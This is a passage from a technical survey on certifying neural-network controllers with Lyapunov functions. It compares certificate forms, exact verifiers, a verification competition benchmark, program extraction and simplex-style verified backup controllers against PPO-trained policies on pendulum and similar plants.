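The region sizes for the pendulum can also be misleading. The controllers treat an angle of 2π as different from 0, although the pendulum is upright in both cases, so a region that spans several turns counts the same positions more than once. The motor makes the task easy too, since its limit is about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. With a limit barely above that torque, the 2024 method succeeded in 60 per cent of runs and the 2025 method in all of them.

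The methods also certify different closed loops. The 2023 and 2024 proofs apply to discrete-time plants. The 2025 proofs assume that the controller responds continuously, so they would not apply to a motor that holds its torque for 0.05 s.

### The shape of the Lyapunov function

A more elaborate V is not always better. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compared several forms of V while keeping the architecture of the controller the same. Their most successful network, called a PLNet, has the form

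V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

Here G is a network built so that the distance between two outputs is always between μ and ν times the distance between the inputs. V is therefore zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights, so the only condition left to check is that V decreases. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, V lies between 0.125‖x‖² and 2‖x‖². The furthest point of a level set is then at most four times as far from the target as the nearest, which rules out long, thin regions.

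Training started from a controller that imitates LQR, because training both networks from random weights often failed. After the first proof, with no retraining, the verifier checked successive rings of states outside the training box until a ring failed the check. The table shows the average certified area over five runs, before and after this expansion.

| Form of V | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Path tracking, before | Path tracking, after |
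|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16 |
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24 |
| Quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 56 |

PLNet did best on the pendulum, but a plain quadratic function did clearly better on path tracking after expansion. The quadratic function was also the fastest, taking 159 s in total on the pendulum, compared with 259 s for PLNet. On the pendulum, both passed the verifier at the first attempt, while the ordinary network needed more than five rounds on average. Yang and colleagues also used quadratic functions for their quadrotors. A designer can therefore try a quadratic V first and turn to a neural one if the certified region is too small.

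### Exact checks and a competition benchmark

Better verifiers could reduce the need for joint training. *Hyperlyve* learns a ReLU network V for a finished controller and divides the state space into the flat-sided pieces on which V is linear. On each piece, the lowest value of V is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. The gradient of V is constant there, so the other condition becomes

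∇V · f(x) < 0

with a fixed vector ∇V and the plant's exact rates of change f(x). The tool checks the pieces in parallel and returns a counterexample from each one that fails, which gives the next round of training more to work with. In an early round on one three-dimensional system, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 s.

*Hyperlyve* certified a pendulum with a small neural controller in 11 s. It took 53 minutes to certify a two-link robot arm with four state variables and a controller with four layers of 64 tanh neurons. Three other methods produced no usable certificate for the arm. The arm's controller is larger than many PPO networks, so the size of a finished network does not by itself prevent a proof. However, this controller was trained together with a different kind of stability certificate, so it was probably better behaved than a typical PPO controller. The paper also proves that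 checking such a V is co-NP-complete, so the problem remains hard in the worst case, on a par with exact verification of ReLU networks.

The yearly competition for neural network verifiers now includes problems of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, which uses a quadrotor in a vertical plane whose controller and V were trained together. In each problem, the verifier must determine whether the Lyapunov condition holds throughout a randomly chosen ring of states between two values of V. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, so a proof does not cover the difference between that network and the real quadrotor. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, and their tool won the competition overall. A related benchmark, cersyve, contains safety certificates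 for nine control tasks with two to six state variables.

In the 2026 competition, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the requirement exactly. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance. The change is particularly relevant to Lyapunov proofs because V falls so little near the target that even a small tolerance could make a state there count as a counterexample to a valid V.

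### Extracting a program from the network

A designer can instead fit a short formula to the PPO network's actions and verify the formula. If one formula does not work everywhere, a program can use different ones in different regions. Unlike the exact conversion to a decision tree, this changes the controller's behaviour, so the proof does not apply to the original network.

The network can still choose most of the actions if the program can override it. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) developed this approach in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* and applied it to an inverted pendulum, among other systems.

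The step-by-step pendulum shows how an override works. Suppose the extracted program is the earlier linear controller, T = −(θ + 0.5ω), whose Lyapunov function V = 6θ² + 4θω + ω² falls by at least 16 per cent per step wherever V ≤ 2. Before each step, the software predicts the next state under the network's torque. If V would still be at most 2, the motor applies that torque; otherwise it applies the program's torque. The pendulum can never leave the region V ≤ 2, whatever the network does, and the proof does not depend on the network's size or smoothness.

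At θ = 0.4 and ω = 0.4, for instance, V is 1.76. If the network output a torque of 0.5, V would rise to 2.54 and the software would override the network. The program's own torque, −0.6, lowers V to 1.43. Any torque between about −6.4 and 0.01 would pass the test, so a network that applies torque in roughly the right direction keeps control.

This rule guarantees safety but not convergence, because the network could let the pendulum sway inside the region forever. A stricter rule accepts the network's torque only if V falls by at least 10 per cent. The program can always achieve this decrease, so the pendulum must converge to the upright position. Under the stricter rule, the acceptable torques in the same state run from about −6.0 to −0.42.

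How often the program intervenes therefore depends on the claim as well as on the network. The earlier controller, for example, settles at a lean of 0.013 rad. Under the safety rule, the program would not intervene there, but under the convergence rule it would have to intervene repeatedly near upright, because V stops falling at the network's resting point. These interventions would remove the offset, but the program would then do much of the final balancing instead of the PPO network.

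### A verified backup controller

The backup can be an LQR controller or one from joint training, as long as it has a certified region. It doesn't have to imitate the network. In this arrangement, called a simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the plant, and a simpler, verified backup takes over before the state leaves the region from which the backup can recover.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to neural controllers in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, with an inverted pendulum among their test cases. Their system returns control to the network after a recovery, and retrains the network using the cases where the backup had to act. Returning control too early could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. In the example, the software could wait until V has dropped from 2 to 1, which takes the backup at most four steps, or 0.2 s.

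The backup's certified region limits what the network may do. The region V ≤ 2 contains no lean of more than 1 rad, so this backup could not protect a PPO controller that swings the pendulum up from below. It also could not protect the competition's pendulum at the start of a run, when V is at least 6. A larger certified region would restrict the network less, so the jointly trained controllers are useful as backups even where PPO performs better.

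### What PPO still offers

PPO needs only a simulator, while the joint methods differentiate through the plant's equations and then have to bound them. This is an advantage only during training, because a proof about the closed loop requires a model of the plant whichever algorithm trained the controller. An override that predicts the next state also requires one. If a trustworthy model already exists for these purposes, training without it gains little.

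PPO's remaining advantage is that it can handle a wider range of tasks. The joint methods mostly bring a plant to rest at a known point or keep it on a simple path. PPO can train a controller on any reward that a simulator can compute. It has trained the running robot, which has 17 state variables and makes repeated contact with the ground, and is much more complex than the systems for which joint training has produced proofs.

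The experiments on joint methods also provide little evidence about performance. They measure the size of the certified region, the computing time and the success rate, but not how much energy the controller uses or how quickly the plant settles. A controller with a large region of attraction can still be slow or wasteful. The closest evidence on how much performance is lost by requiring a guarantee comes from the method that adds reachable sets to a reward. That evidence concerns safety over a limited time, so it cannot show how a jointly trained stabilising controller would compare with PPO.

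Joint training can fail on small networks too, as the basic method usually did for the docking spacecraft. A designer with a small, well-modelled plant and a single target should still probably try LQR and joint training before PPO. If the task needs PPO but the plant must stay within a region that can be certified using a simpler controller, a verified backup controller can guarantee this without any proof about the PPO network.
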